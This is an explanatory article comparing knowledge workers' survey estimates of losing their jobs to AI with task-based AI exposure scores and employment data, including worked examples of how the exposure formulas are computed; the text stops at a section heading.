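# How knowledge workers judge their job security as AI improves, and how their expectations compare with measured displacement risk

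## What is being compared: perceived security, AI exposure and job loss

Knowledge workers are people whose jobs consist mainly of producing, analysing or applying information, such as programmers, accountants and lawyers. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of that work, and researchers study what this means for these workers in two separate ways. Some ask workers how likely they are to lose their jobs. Others, mostly economists, estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could do and then track employment in the occupations with the highest estimates. Both groups report percentages, but those percentages measure different things.

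Suppose a computer programmer in the United States puts the chance of losing her job to AI in the next twelve months at 10 per cent. Her occupation scores 75 per cent, the highest of any occupation, on a measure of exposure to AI that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in March 2026. Among the quarter of American workers whose occupations score highest, unemployment is about 3 per cent and has not risen systematically since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

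Her 10 per cent measures something different from the 75 per cent and the 3 per cent, so she may be neither as complacent as the first comparison suggests nor as jumpy as the second does. The 75 per cent is roughly the share of programmers' working time spent on tasks that people already bring to Claude at work, with half credit for tasks the person and the model do together. It describes the work and doesn't predict job losses by any date. The 3 per cent covers people who have no job and are looking for one, however their last job ended. It is not quite a rate of job loss, because a programmer who loses one job and starts another within a fortnight may never be counted. Her 10 per cent concerns one person, one cause and one future year. She may also know things that an occupational average leaves out, such as that her employer is about to lose its largest client, or that only she understands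 the payroll system.

### What a worker believes

Perceived job security is a worker's own judgement of how likely they are to keep their present job. Psychologists have mostly studied its opposite, job insecurity. In *Job Insecurity*, a review of the field, Shoss (2017) defined this as a perceived threat to the continuity or stability of a person's current job. The definition excludes the threat's causes and consequences, so a programmer who fears AI and one who fears a merger are insecure in the same sense. Researchers can then ask how much of the insecurity AI explains.

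Psychologists also distinguish between quantitative and qualitative job insecurity, as Vota and Errichiello (2025) explain in *Job insecurity and equilibrium determinacy in a rational expectations, New Keynesian model*. Quantitative insecurity is a threat to the job itself, while qualitative insecurity is a threat to what makes the job worth having, such as pay growth, career prospects or the chance to learn. A programmer who expects to keep her job but spend her days checking AI-written code may have a lot of qualitative insecurity and no quantitative insecurity, so a question about losing her job would not pick up her concern.

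The same literature separates a cognitive part of insecurity, the judgement of how likely job loss is, from an affective part, the worry about it. Worry can be strong even when the stated probability is low, because it also depends on how serious the loss would be. A programmer with a large mortgage, a work visa and a 5 per cent chance of losing her job may sleep badly, while a colleague a year from retirement may put his chance at 40 per cent and not mind much. Dominitz and Manski (1996), in *Perceptions of Economic Insecurity*, pointed to research on crime, where fear and perceived risk need not go together and may even be inversely related for some crimes. So a poll of how many workers are worried about AI and a poll of the average chance they give to losing their jobs can differ without contradicting each other.

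That is one reason economists prefer to ask for a number. Dominitz and Manski gave others. "Fairly likely" means different things to different people, so researchers can't tell whether two workers who choose it agree. A handful of verbal options also records less detail, and a question such as how "economically secure" someone feels leaves the respondent to decide what it is about. In their Survey of Economic Expectations, a national telephone survey in the United States, interviewers asked people in work for "the percent chance that you will lose your job" during the next 12 months. They first explained the scale: 2 or 5 per cent might mean almost no chance, 45 or 55 per cent a roughly even chance, and 95 or 98 per cent near certainty.

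In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) made the theoretical case for asking people for probabilities directly. Economists assume that people act on probabilities, but they usually observe only the actions, and many combinations of beliefs and preferences can lead to the same action. A programmer who puts off buying a flat may expect to lose her job, or she may just dislike debt. Asking her how likely she thinks she is to lose her job helps to distinguish between these explanations.

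Survey respondents may give a percentage chance of losing their job without having one in mind. Dickerson and Green (2009), in *Fears and realisations of employment insecurity*, could test this because a German household survey changed its answer scale in 1999. Before then, respondents rated their risk of job loss in words, from "definitely" to "definitely not". Afterwards, they answered the same question on an eleven-point scale from 0 to 100. The numbers predicted who went on to lose their jobs somewhat better than the words had, although earlier studies that Dickerson and Green cite found no difference between the two kinds of scale, or some reason to prefer words. Percentages also let researchers compare expectations with the share of people who later lose their jobs, which they can't do with answers like "fairly worried".

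The expected probability of displacement is the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that a worker gives to losing their job to AI or automation within a stated period. It is narrower than the probability Dominitz and Manski asked for because it covers only some causes of job loss. Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of losing her job for any reason cannot consistently see a 15 per cent chance of losing it to AI over the same months. The period matters at least as much, since a 10 per cent risk every year comes to about 41 per cent over five years (1 − 0.9⁵), while a 10 per cent risk over five years is only about 2 per cent a year.

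### From tasks to jobs

AI competence is what AI systems can do to a usable standard, whether judged from tests or from a worker's own use of them. AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. The most widely cited scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which counts a task as exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. The paper defines exposure as a proxy for economic impact "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects". A high score for programming could therefore mean that a programmer gets twice as much done and keeps her job, or that her employer no longer needs her.

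AI exposure is hard to compare with job security partly because it describes tasks rather than whole jobs. A programmer writes code, but she also finds out what a client wants, decides which faults can wait, and is responsible for the system when it fails. Eloundou and colleagues treated each job as a set of tasks and thought in 2023 that AI would rarely do nearly all the work in any occupation, though better models may make that judgement outdated. What happens to a job depends on the tasks that AI doesn't do. SHRM's *Automation, Generative AI, and Job Displacement Risk in U.S. Employment*, a 2025 brief from the American association of human resources professionals, explains that a mostly automated job might disappear if technical advances automate the remaining tasks or the employer gives them to other staff. Neither is easy if those tasks need a highly skilled person, so the job may last.

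An employer can also cut jobs when AI takes over only part of each person's work. Suppose ten programmers spend half their time writing code, and AI halves that time. The same output now needs a quarter less labour, so the employer could manage with seven or eight people. It could instead keep all ten and build more software, if customers will pay for it, and the exposure score would be the same in either case.

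In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe these scores as "signals, not forecasts". They also doubt that a list of tasks captures a job, because it leaves out tacit knowledge, working relationships and the way one task leads into the next. Scores can also become outdated. Those of Eloundou and colleagues reflect what GPT-4 could do in early 2023, and many analysts have kept using them even though AI has become much more capable since then.

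Even where AI could do the work, a human may keep it. Eloundou and colleagues rate authorising drug refills for pharmacies as fully exposed, yet Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. Legal constraints and the need for a human to check the result are among the reasons Anthropic gives for use lagging behind capability. A nontechnical barrier is anything of this sort, other than a limit of the technology, that keeps a human in a job. In its 2026 survey of American workers, SHRM offered respondents four kinds:

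- a law or regulation that prevents full automation of the job;
- clients or customers who prefer a person in the role;
- cost, where human labour is cheaper;
- the employer's own policies, practices or managerial decisions.

SHRM considers a job at high risk of displacement if automation already handles at least half its tasks and no such barrier exists. It says explicitly that the result is an estimate of risk, not a forecast.

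An employer's policy of keeping people in certain roles is a nontechnical barrier. It differs from perceived organisational support, which is a worker's belief that the employer values their contribution and cares about their wellbeing. A worker can have good reason to believe this about an employer that has made no commitment to keep anyone.

### How jobs end, and how they fail to begin

A separation is the end of a person's employment with an employer for any reason, including resignation, retirement or dismissal. Displacement is the elimination of a job because technology has made the worker unnecessary or reduced the number of workers needed.

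The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the word more broadly. In *Worker Displacement* (2026), it counts employees aged 20 or over as displaced if they lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work for them, or the employer abolished their position or shift. This includes a bookkeeper whose firm goes bankrupt, and the categories do not separate positions abolished because of AI from the rest. The table applies the different definitions to one programmer.

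| What happens | Separation? | Displacement by technology? | Displaced in the official US count? | Job loss in the usual survey question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her employer lays her off because AI has reduced the work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her employer closes after losing a lawsuit | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Her employer dismisses her for misconduct | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| She resigns for a better offer | Yes | No | No | No |
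| She retires, and AI absorbs her work | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| She is a graduate, and the post she would have applied for never opens because of AI | No | No, as no existing job ends | No | No |

The number of jobs can fall without layoffs, as when AI takes over a retiring programmer's work or a junior post never opens. This hurts the people who would have applied for those jobs. According to the technology news site TechInformed, the Bureau projects that employment of computer programmers will fall 6 per cent between 2024 and 2034. A fall of that size over ten years need not involve any layoffs.

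Anthropic looks at slower hiring separately from unemployment. The unemployment rate covers only people looking for work, and young people who cannot find a first job may stay in education or leave the labour force instead. Surveys of employed people also miss them. For example, every programmer in a firm could be right to feel safe even if the firm has stopped hiring graduates.

The probability of job loss that workers state also depends on how likely they are to quit. Manski and Straub (1999), in *Worker Perceptions of Job Insecurity in the Mid-1990s*, treated job loss and quitting as competing risks, meaning that whichever happens first rules out the other. Suppose a programmer sees a 20 per cent chance that her employer will cut her post this year and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance that she will already have left. Her chance of losing the job is then 10 per cent, although the chance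 that the post will be cut is still 20 per cent. Some researchers deal with this by asking about every route at once. Mueller and Spinnewijn (2022), in *Expectations Data, Labor Market and Job Search*, reproduce a Danish question in which workers divide 100 points among staying with their employer, being laid off, quitting, and leaving for other reasons.

### Losing this job and finding the next one

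Dickerson and Green use "job insecurity" to mean uncertainty about keeping one's present job. Their wider term, "employment insecurity", also includes uncertainty about the content of the work and about future prospects in the labour market. The loss a worker should expect then depends on how likely she is to lose her job and how much worse off that would leave her, given her out-of-work benefits, how long she takes to find another job, and how good that job is.

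Manski and Straub combined people's answers about losing a job with their answers about the search that would follow, into a measure they called composite job insecurity. Suppose two workers each give a 10 per cent chance of losing their job, but one thinks she would have an 80 per cent chance of finding another as good and the other thinks she would have a 20 per cent chance. Their answers imply that the first has a 2 per cent chance of losing her job and failing to replace it, and the second an 8 per cent chance. A survey covering only the present job would record them as equally secure.

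The difference is likely to matter more with AI than with trouble at a single firm. Programmers whose employer fails can apply to other firms, but if AI reduces the need for programmers everywhere, other programming jobs become scarce just as they lose their own.

Mueller and Spinnewijn found that many surveys include questions about losing a job but few include questions about finding one, probably because a survey of the general population reaches too few unemployed people to make the extra questions worthwhile.

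The Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks what happens to people after they lose a job, though its figures combine all causes. Between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million Americans were displaced, by its definition, from jobs they had held for at least three years. By January 2026, 66.1 per cent of them were working again, 18.3 per cent were unemployed, and the rest had left the labour force. A similar share, 65.3 per cent, were working again among people who had lost management, professional and related jobs, the category that includes most knowledge workers. Among displaced workers who had gone from one full-time job to another, about 49 per cent were earning at least as much as before, down from about 62 per cent in the survey two years earlier.

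## How likely workers think it is that AI will take their jobs

The average American worker sees a 20 per cent chance of losing their job to generative AI, such as ChatGPT, within two years (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026, *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*). But when SHRM asked workers in 2025 about the next five years, 39 per cent put the chance at zero and most put it at 10 per cent or less. In February 2026, 18 per cent of employees told Gallup they were very or somewhat likely to lose their job to new technology within five years (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). In June, 53 per cent of adults worried that AI could put them or someone they live with out of work (Reuters, 2026, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work*).

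All four results are from the United States and date from 2025 and the first half of 2026. Much of the disagreement between them arises because the pollsters asked different questions and summarised the answers differently.

| Source | What respondents judged | Period | Who answered, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartley and colleagues | The probability, from 0 to 100%, that "you will lose your job due to generative AI" | Two years | Users of AI at work from the second survey wave; all workers in March 2026 | Mean of 20%: 25% among users of AI at work, 18% among others |
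| SHRM | How likely the employer is, from 0 to 100%, to eliminate the job because generative AI "has made the role obsolete" | Five years | 9,146 workers in 46 occupations, 2025 | 39% answered zero; most answered 10% or less |
| Kemp, for Gallup | How likely new technology, automation, robots or AI are to eliminate the current job | Five years | 23,717 employees, February 2026 | 18% "very" or "somewhat" likely |
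| Reuters, with Ipsos | Whether they worry that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work | None | 4,531 adults, June 2026 | 53% worried, 37% not worried |

### A mean of 20 per cent and a median near 5

Hartley and colleagues surveyed 25,146 people online in six quarterly waves, from December 2024 to March 2026. About 7,500 of them used generative AI at work. Dynata, a market research company, supplied the sample, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the age, sex, education and race of American workers.

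The first wave of the survey did not include the question about risk, and in the next four the researchers put it only to people who used AI at work. They first asked non-users in March 2026, so the 18 per cent for non-users and the 20 per cent for all workers both depend on a single wave. Even then, the survey ended before the question for anyone who had never heard of generative AI. Those people probably don't expect to lose their jobs to it, so the mean for all workers may be a little lower than 20 per cent.

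The answers also varied widely around the mean. Among non-users, 53 per cent put the chance below 5 per cent, as did 40 per cent of users. Together they make up about half of all respondents, so the median answer was close to 5 per cent. Non-users averaged 18 per cent, so those among them who answered 5 per cent or more must have averaged between 33 and 38 per cent.

Ten invented workers show how this happens. Suppose they give these chances of losing their jobs to AI, in per cent:

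0, 0, 0, 2, 3, 5, 20, 40, 50, 80

The ten answers add up to 200, so the mean is 20 per cent. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, at 4 per cent. The two most pessimistic workers account for 13 of the mean's 20 percentage points. If the most pessimistic worker had answered 30 per cent instead of 80, the mean would be 15 per cent and the median would not change.

The mean is the figure to compare with the share of workers who later lose their jobs, because if the ten workers are right on average, two of them will lose theirs. It is less useful for describing a typical worker. A reader told that "the average worker" sees a one-in-five chance will probably picture someone fairly anxious, but six of these ten put the chance at 5 per cent or less.

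Using the median also brings the survey's result much closer to SHRM's. If the yearly risk is constant, a 5 per cent chance over two years is about 12 per cent over five, only slightly more than most of SHRM's respondents gave. A 20 per cent chance over two years would be 43 per cent over five, which would make the two surveys look irreconcilable.

The two surveys still asked different questions. SHRM asked whether the employer would eliminate the job "regardless of whether or not you are still working in the position". A programmer who plans to resign before her job is eliminated could therefore give SHRM a much higher estimate than she would give Hartley and colleagues. SHRM's wording and longer period should both raise estimates, so its respondents may have been somewhat less worried than Hartley and colleagues' respondents, or they may have paid little attention to the number of years.

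SHRM surveyed 20,262 workers in more than 750 occupations, but analysed expectations only in the 46 occupations with at least 100 respondents. It did not weight the answers and warns that they do not represent the country as a whole.

The 20 per cent figure may be too high even as a mean. Numbers typed at random between 0 and 100 average 50, so if one respondent in ten answered that way, they would account for 5 of the 20 points while barely affecting the median. Hartley and colleagues used attention checks, but these don't catch every careless respondent. Some people may also have answered 50 because they had no idea.

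A comparison with job loss from all causes also makes it seem likely that some respondents gave AI a higher number because it was the only cause the question mentioned. Hartley and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in which workers in 2024 put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13 per cent on average, or about 24 per cent over two years. If generative AI accounted for 20 of those 24 points, only four would be left for bankruptcies, mergers, budget cuts and dismissals. Workers may have become more pessimistic between 2024 and 2026, and the two samples differ, which could also explain part of the gap.

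### What counts as "likely"

Gallup's 18 per cent is a share of people, while the 20 per cent mean is an average of probabilities, so the similarity between them doesn't confirm either figure. If every worker put the chance at 20 per cent, the mean would be 20 per cent, but hardly anyone would tell Gallup that they were likely to lose their job. The ten invented workers happen to produce similar figures on both measures. If they count a chance of 50 per cent or more as "likely", two of the ten would say they were likely to lose their job.

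Respondents decide for themselves how probable job loss must be before they call it "likely", and most who do call it likely choose "somewhat" rather than "very". Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that in most of Gallup's surveys between 2023 and early 2026, only 3 to 4 per cent of workers thought it *very* likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years. For the first quarter of 2026, Makridis puts "somewhat" and "very" likely together at roughly 19 per cent. A journalist could therefore use the same question to report that about one worker in 25 expects to lose their job, or that nearly one in five does.

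Gallup's question is broader than the other two because it includes robots and every other new technology. A warehouse worker who expects a machine to replace her but has never thought about ChatGPT would count towards Gallup's 18 per cent but should answer zero to Hartley and colleagues' question. However, Gallup probably has the best sample of the three. It draws employees at random from a panel that was also recruited at random, and *‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) gives a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. Gallup's figure was 23 per cent among people whose employers had adopted AI.

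### Worry about a job, or about a household

The 53 per cent in the Reuters poll is the highest of the four figures and the only one that covers other people's jobs, which could account for much of the difference. In September 2026, 27 per cent of American workers worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). If a respondent in a household with two earners has a 27 per cent chance of worrying about each job, independently of the other, the chance of worrying about at least one is 47 per cent (1 − 0.73²). In reality, someone who worries about one job is more likely to worry about the other, which lowers the figure, while a third earner raises it.

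The poll also covered all adults, so a retired man who fears for his daughter's job counts as worried. Gallup's workforce survey would not include him because he has no job to lose.

Worry about jobs was fairly even across age groups, sexes and levels of education, but 61 per cent of Democrats were worried, compared with 47 per cent of Republicans. College graduates use AI more and do more of the work it can do, so careful estimates of job risk should vary with education. The answers may partly reflect a general view of AI, since 73 per cent of the same respondents were worried about its spread.

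The share of workers counted as worried is much lower under a stricter measure. *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, 2026) used a December 2025 survey of about 1,300 American household heads, who rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they were worried about losing their job to AI. About 10 per cent of workers chose 4 or 5 and were counted as worried. Someone who worries a little about AI might choose 2 or 3 on that scale but still answer yes to a pollster who offers only yes or no.

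### Programmers and financial analysts expect the most

Expectations of job loss vary widely between occupations, and knowledge workers have some of the highest. In SHRM's survey, workers' median estimate of their chance of losing their job to generative AI reached 20 per cent in only five of the 46 occupations, four of them computer and mathematical. At least half the workers in each of those five occupations therefore gave a chance of 20 per cent or more. As a group, they are far more worried than the workers whose estimates averaged 20 per cent.

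SHRM also asked about automation of every kind, and seven occupations reached 20 per cent. Five were again in computing, and the other two were financial and investment analysts, and construction and building inspectors. The next four occupations, two of them in human resources, were between 11 and 12 per cent. Accountants and auditors are among the 15 occupations with the highest medians for generative AI, and so are customer service representatives.

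SHRM expects generative AI to let fewer computer programmers do the same work, but doubts that the occupation will disappear. Its definition of displacement includes such reductions in staff, so a programmer who thinks her team of ten will shrink to seven, but doesn't know who will go, could reasonably put her own chance of displacement at 30 per cent.

Gallup's early 2026 figures also show that nearly a third of workers in finance and insurance thought it likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years, according to the management site People Managing People, compared with 18 per cent of all workers.

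Hartley and colleagues give means for some occupations, but only for people who already use AI at work. Software developers and programmers gave an average chance of 26.4 per cent, while lawyers and judicial clerks gave 10.9 per cent. AI use is common in both groups, so the difference suggests that "knowledge workers" are too broad a group for a single figure. Many of the other occupations had too few respondents for their means to be informative. Data scientists averaged 14 per cent, for example, but only 15 took part and about half of them used AI at work, so the mean is based on about eight answers. If one of those people changed their answer from 0 to 90, the mean would rise by about 11 points.

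### Why knowledge workers can feel both safer and more threatened

Other surveys seem to show that knowledge workers are the least concerned about their jobs. Each year ADP, a payroll company, surveys more than 39,000 workers in 36 countries and territories, asking whether they agree that their job is safe from elimination. In the United Kingdom, 34 per cent of knowledge workers strongly agreed, compared with 19 per cent of people in repetitive roles, according to ADP's *Only one in four UK workers feel confident their job is safe* (2026). Worldwide, the figures were 30 per cent for knowledge workers, 18 per cent for skilled task workers and 16 per cent for repetitive task workers, according to ADP's global report, Hayes and Northup's *Job Insecurity*.

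For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, and asked those in work how likely AI or automation was to replace their job within ten years. Forty per cent of white-collar workers considered it at least somewhat likely, compared with 29 per cent of manual and service workers.

The main difference is that ADP asked about job loss from any cause, while Jacobs asked only about job loss from AI. Suppose a programmer sees a 4 per cent chance of losing her job to AI this year and a 4 per cent chance of losing it for other reasons, for a total of 8 per cent. A warehouse packer sees a 2 per cent chance of losing his to AI and a 12 per cent chance of losing it because orders fall or the site closes, for a total of 14 per cent. The programmer would be right to feel safer overall than the packer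 but more threatened by AI.

Workers in finance and insurance were the most confident of any sector in ADP's worldwide results, with 29 per cent strongly agreeing that their jobs were safe. But nearly a third of Gallup's American respondents in the same sector expected technology to eliminate their job. The confident and the worried may be different people, since each group is a minority of the sector.

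Some of the job security that knowledge workers report may come more from their rank than from the kind of work they do. Hayes and Northup found that 35 per cent of executives and upper managers strongly agreed that their jobs were safe, compared with 21 per cent of frontline managers and 18 per cent of people who manage no one. Hayes and Northup suggest this is because senior people know more about how the organisation is doing and have more say over staffing. If a larger share of knowledge workers than of packers hold senior posts, knowledge workers will report more security as a group, even if a junior analyst feels no safer than a packer.

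The two surveys also use very different thresholds. ADP's figures include only people who *strongly* agreed that their job was safe, which two thirds of British knowledge workers did not. Jacobs's 40 per cent includes everyone who answered "somewhat likely" or higher, over a period twice as long as Gallup's. Such a low threshold and long period would produce a high figure in almost any occupation.

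When ADP asked about AI separately, only 8 per cent of British workers strongly feared that it would replace them, according to *Nearly half of UK workers now use AI at least weekly* (2026). Just 25 per cent strongly agreed that their jobs were safe, so most of those who did not strongly agree also had no strong fear of AI. British knowledge workers were the most positive about AI, with 27 per cent strongly agreeing that it would benefit their role, compared with 6 per cent of repetitive task workers. This is compatible with Jacobs's findings, because a lawyer can expect AI to help her next year and to replace her in nine years. ADP also surveyed workers in July and August 2025, almost a year before Jacobs did, and AI improved a great deal in between.

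The two surveys also group workers differently. ADP classifies people by the type of work they do, whatever their industry, according to the trade magazine The Global Recruiter's account of the previous year's edition. Jacobs groups them by occupation, and the white-collar group includes clerical and sales staff as well as professionals and managers. Jacobs would count a clerk who enters invoices all day as a white-collar worker, but ADP may well count him as a repetitive task worker. If such clerks fear AI, their answers raise the white-collar figure in Jacobs's survey and lower the confidence of repetitive task workers in ADP's.

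Finally, Jacobs's figures combine four countries, and India affects the comparison most. Jacobs recruited respondents online, which in India reaches mostly educated people in cities. White-collar workers made up 84 per cent of the Indian sample, compared with 65 to 71 per cent in the other countries. Indian respondents were also more concerned about automation, so they raise the white-collar average more than the manual one. The gap between 40 and 29 per cent may therefore be wider than in a typical country.

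## How AI exposure is calculated from the tasks in a job

Software developers rate their own chance of losing their jobs to AI much higher than lawyers do. Whether that difference is reasonable depends partly on how much of each occupation's work AI can do. Researchers estimate this from lists of tasks, usually those in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database covering roughly a thousand occupations. The tasks listed for acute care nurses, for example, include setting up, operating or monitoring invasive equipment such as ventilators, and those for online merchants include emailing customers to confirm their orders.

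### Scoring a twenty-task occupation

Eloundou and colleagues used a version of O*NET with 19,265 tasks. A rater applied the test of half the time at equal quality to each one, counting quality as equal if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. The rater chose between three main ratings:

- E0, no exposure: AI would not halve the time, or would lower the quality.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot such as ChatGPT could halve the time by itself.
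- E2, exposure with extra software: the chatbot alone could not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.

An occupation's score, which the paper calls β, is then:

β = (share of tasks rated E1) + ½ × (share of tasks rated E2)

Tasks rated E2 get half credit because someone must first invest in the software. Tasks that O*NET labels "core" to the occupation count twice as much as "supplemental" tasks.

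Take an invented occupation, grants officer at a charity, with 12 core tasks and 8 supplemental ones.

| Rating | Example | Core tasks | Supplemental tasks | Total weight | Credit | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Drafting an application | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| E2 | Checking spending against the accounts system | 5 | 3 | 13 | ½ | 6.5 |
| E0 | Visiting a project | 4 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
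| Total | | 12 | 8 | 32 | | 15.5 |

The grants officer's score is 15.5 ÷ 32, or 0.48. It reflects which tasks AI could help her finish in half the time or less, not the share of her total working time that AI could save. If all twenty tasks take equally long and she uses a chatbot to halve the time for the six E1 tasks, she saves 15 per cent of her week. If the chatbot did those six tasks in seconds, she would save 30 per cent, but her score would still be 0.48. A task whose time AI cuts by 45 per cent adds nothing to the score. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50 per cent threshold somewhat arbitrary, and they expected real savings to be smaller than the raters' estimates.

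The result also depends on how O*NET divides a job into tasks. Barbers have reasonably high exposure, which Eloundou and colleagues attribute to a calculation that doesn't account for how important each task is. If booking appointments and ordering supplies are listed as separate tasks, each can count as much as cutting hair.

Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, both rated the tasks. The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, so they knew the technology better than they knew most of the occupations. They agreed with GPT-4 on 81 per cent of tasks about whether a chatbot alone could halve the time, but much of that agreement could arise by chance. Each side rated only about 15 per cent of tasks as directly exposed, and two raters who picked 15 per cent of tasks at random would agree about 75 per cent of the time,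 mostly on tasks that neither had picked. Human and GPT-4 scores for whole occupations were much closer, probably because errors on individual tasks partly cancel out in an average.

### Adding what people already use AI for

At Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory built a score that starts from the same O*NET task list but adds records of how people use Claude. Software matches each anonymised conversation to the task it most resembles.

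Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) set out the formula in *Who Counts as Exposed?*. A task scores zero unless it appears at least 100 times in work-related use of Claude and has a rating of at least 0.5 from Eloundou and colleagues. A task that meets both conditions scores from 0.5, if people only do it with Claude's help, to 1, if they hand it over to Claude entirely. The occupation's score is the average over all its tasks, weighted by Claude's estimate of how much time each one takes.

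Suppose five of the grants officer's tasks pass both tests. Two of them together take up 10 per cent of her time, and people hand them over entirely. The other three together take up 20 per cent, and people do them with Claude's help. Her occupation scores 0.20 (0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5), less than half its β of 0.48.

Among real occupations, computer and mathematical jobs score 94 per cent on β but 33 per cent on Anthropic's measure, so programmers' 75 per cent on that measure is high even for computing. About 30 per cent of American workers are in occupations that score zero on it, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders.

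Some of this gap is AI capability that nobody has used yet, and some is probably error in β. GPT-4's ratings gave general paediatricians a score of 0.48, although much of their work is examining children in person. Anthropic's data also covers only its own customers, so a low score on its measure can mean that people in the occupation use other AI. For example, a lawyer who uses a specialised legal product may not appear in Claude's records.

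Claude's users also differ greatly from the workforce. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) report that computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 per cent of American employment but 32 per cent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 per cent of business ones. When they reweighted the score to match the workforce, its association with official projections of job growth shrank by 45 per cent. Anthropic's published formula may be less sensitive to this mismatch than their result suggests, because once a task has reached 100 observations, further conversations about it don't count. But tasks in an occupation whose members rarely use Claude may never reach 100, however much AI could do for those workers. Usage records also cover people who work with AI better than people it has replaced, who no longer use it at work.

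Agreement between the two scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic's formula gives zero to any task that Eloundou and colleagues rated zero, however many people use Claude for it. Combining more measures only partly solves this. According to TechInformed, the Bureau of Labor Statistics now sorts occupations into four levels of relative exposure using five sources: three estimates of what AI could do, and records of use from Claude and Microsoft Copilot. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, warns that measures which share O*NET data are not wholly independent. Averaging them can reduce the effect of each measure's quirks but can't correct a mistake in the task list they share.

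### Economists: 10, 50 or 80 per cent exposed

Many later studies use GPT-4's ratings, but other models can give different ones. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the same tasks and instructions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The average job's exposure ranged from 14 to 51 per cent depending on the model, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. One model rated 3 per cent of occupations as high risk, and another rated 51 per cent that way. Switching models even turned an estimated loss of jobs into a gain.

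The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 had rated economists 10 per cent exposed, while GPT-5 rated them just over 50 per cent and Claude 80 per cent. The ratings cover only what consumer AI tools could already speed up, which corresponds to E1 alone, so they are not comparable with β scores such as the grants officer's 0.48.

Some sources, including Yin's own IZA World of Labor article, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), describe 14 and 51 per cent as the share of *occupations* with high exposure. The figures are probably averages, because the working paper's abstract reports a 3.6-fold difference in *mean* exposure, which matches the ratio of 51 to 14.

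Newer models have information about more capable AI, which explains some of the disagreement. GPT-5's scores were about twice GPT-4's. But Gemini 2.5 is also newer than GPT-4, and it gave the lowest scores of the three new models. The models also seem to have interpreted the question differently. Claude gave high ratings to supervisory jobs, from chief executives to factory supervisors, while Gemini rated them very low. Lund and colleagues note that the models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that combine mental and physical work.

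With different instructions, models can agree closely. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three recent models rated 17,951 tasks using a rubric with a separate check for tasks that AI can't physically do. Their average scores were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1, and their scores for occupations correlated at about 0.97. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), the index matched Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings about equally well whichever model was used, with correlations from 0.74 to 0.78. Some of the instability that Yin and colleagues found may therefore come from the 2023 instructions rather than from the use of AI raters.

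A high correlation across all occupations is weaker evidence that two measures agree about knowledge work, though. Any sensible rater will put programmers above roofers, and differences like that can produce a high correlation even if the raters disagree about office jobs. The scores in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* had a correlation of about 0.92 with β overall, but only about 0.4 among tasks that passed the physical check. Some of the drop is because the two measure somewhat different things. Still, they could easily give different answers about whether an accountant is more exposed than a lawyer.

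### Credit for software that does not exist yet

Even if every rater agreed, an occupation's score would depend on how much credit is given to tasks that need extra software. Eloundou and colleagues gave them half credit. Mouchel and colleagues had seven models re-rate O*NET's tasks with updated instructions, then calculated how many Americans work in occupations that score above 0.5 at different levels of credit.

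| Credit for tasks that need extra software | Grants officer's score | Workers above 0.5, using GPT-4's 2023 ratings | Workers above 0.5, using Mouchel and colleagues' calibrated ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 0.48 | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 0.69 | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

The choice between rows depends on how much a possible future tool should count today, and no data can settle that. On the 2023 ratings, the choice changes the number of "exposed" workers by a factor of 13. It also determines whether the newer ratings make AI look like more or less of a threat than the old ones.

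Scores for individual occupations changed even more. At half credit, court reporters fell from 0.96 on the 2023 ratings to 0.21 on the new ones, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. AI did not get worse at transcribing speech in those three years, so the court reporters' lower score must be due to the method. The newer raters had to split each task into parts and rate it by the part that takes up most of the time. They also had background material on AI and on each occupation, and Mouchel and colleagues adjusted the results towards observed use of Claude. Because these changes were made together, it's unclear from the comparison which one mattered most for court reporters.

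The stricter method misses some uses of AI. Among tasks with measurable Claude use, 24 per cent received the lowest rating, mostly because drafting is only a small part of the work. A worker with a low score may therefore still have a use for AI.

### How the ratings go out of date

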